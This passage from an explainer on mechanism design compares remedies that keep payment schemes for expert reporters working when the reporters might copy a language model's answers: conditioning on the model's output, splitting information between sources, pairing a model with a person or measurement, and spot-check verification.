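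For free text, Zhang and colleagues tried a rougher version on reviews of 500 machine learning papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 ratings, one for each aspect of the paper. The method treated each set of ratings as a vector, removed the component in the direction of a generated review's ratings, and measured how similar the remainders were. This separated human reviewers from simulated cheaters better than ordinary similarity did, but it has no theoretical guarantee.

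### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main cost | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the shared answer | Model queries for each task | The designer knows which model the reporters use | Reporters use another model, or experts have little to add |
| Give the sources different information | Two versions of each task | The reporters don't pass both versions to one model | Each source becomes less accurate |
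| Pair a model with a person or a measurement | A person's time or new data | The second source works without the model | The person copies the model |
| Verify a sample | Expert time, or a wait for outcomes | Working makes a reporter's answers or forecasts more accurate | The truth arrives too late, or the expert copies too |

Conditioning on the shared answer is usually the cheapest remedy, but if the designer conditions on the wrong model, copying can still earn more than working. Suppose the copiers use one model and the designer uses another, each model is right 80% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two exact copiers then earn 26.9 points, while honest reporters earn 11.5.

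If the designer has several candidate models, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score once for each and paying the lowest score. A copier then does badly, but only if the list includes the model they copied from. In the paper's test with copiers who chose between two models, this method was the most consistent.

The payment also shrinks when experts rightly agree with the model. Two independent reporters earn 11.5 points with an 80% accurate model, but 3.4 with a 95% accurate one. To cover $2 of effort, the designer would have to pay about $17 per 100 points with the 80% accurate model, about $58 with the 95% accurate one, and about $280 with a 99% accurate one.

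Conditioning can reward mistakes if the model is better than the people. If the model is always right, reporters who are also always right earn nothing, because their answers never vary within a group. But two reporters who share a misconception about 10% of the companies, and are right about the rest, earn 18 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method only where human judgement is the standard. A designer should be more cautious with current models than the tests suggest, since all five models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

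The investor could give the sources different information by letting A read a company's accounts and B interview its customers. This can be worthwhile even though it may make each source less accurate. Two 80% accurate sources with an error correlation of 0.5 are right on 85.7% of the answers they agree on. Two independent sources do as well if each is right 71% of the time, although they agree less often. The remedy fails if A and B paste their material into the same model and its output reflects its prior assumptions about the company instead of that material.

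**The designer can pair a model with a person or a measurement.** A person who works without the model may make quite different mistakes from the model's. But the designer shouldn't pay that person for matching the model, because copying it would earn more than working. A measurement that reporters can't look up, such as sales records from a payment company, is a safer basis for their pay. If the records point to the right outcome 80% of the time, independently of the reporters and the model, working earns 18 points and copying a 60% accurate model earns 6.

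**Verifying a sample** is the only one of these remedies that can measure accuracy directly. The designer doesn't need to know which model the reporters use, and the trusted evaluator doesn't have to be perfect. In this section's first example, the designer must check 20% of companies if the evaluator is always right, and 25% if the evaluator is right 90% of the time. The evaluator must not consult the model, though, or the check will reward reporters for copying it.

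The designer may also be able to make fewer checks by using the reports to decide what to check. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) does this for peer grading with two possible grades. For startups, the main difficulty is waiting for outcomes. In the meantime, the investor could pay reporters according to a conditioned score and hold back part of their pay until the outcomes of a random sample are known.
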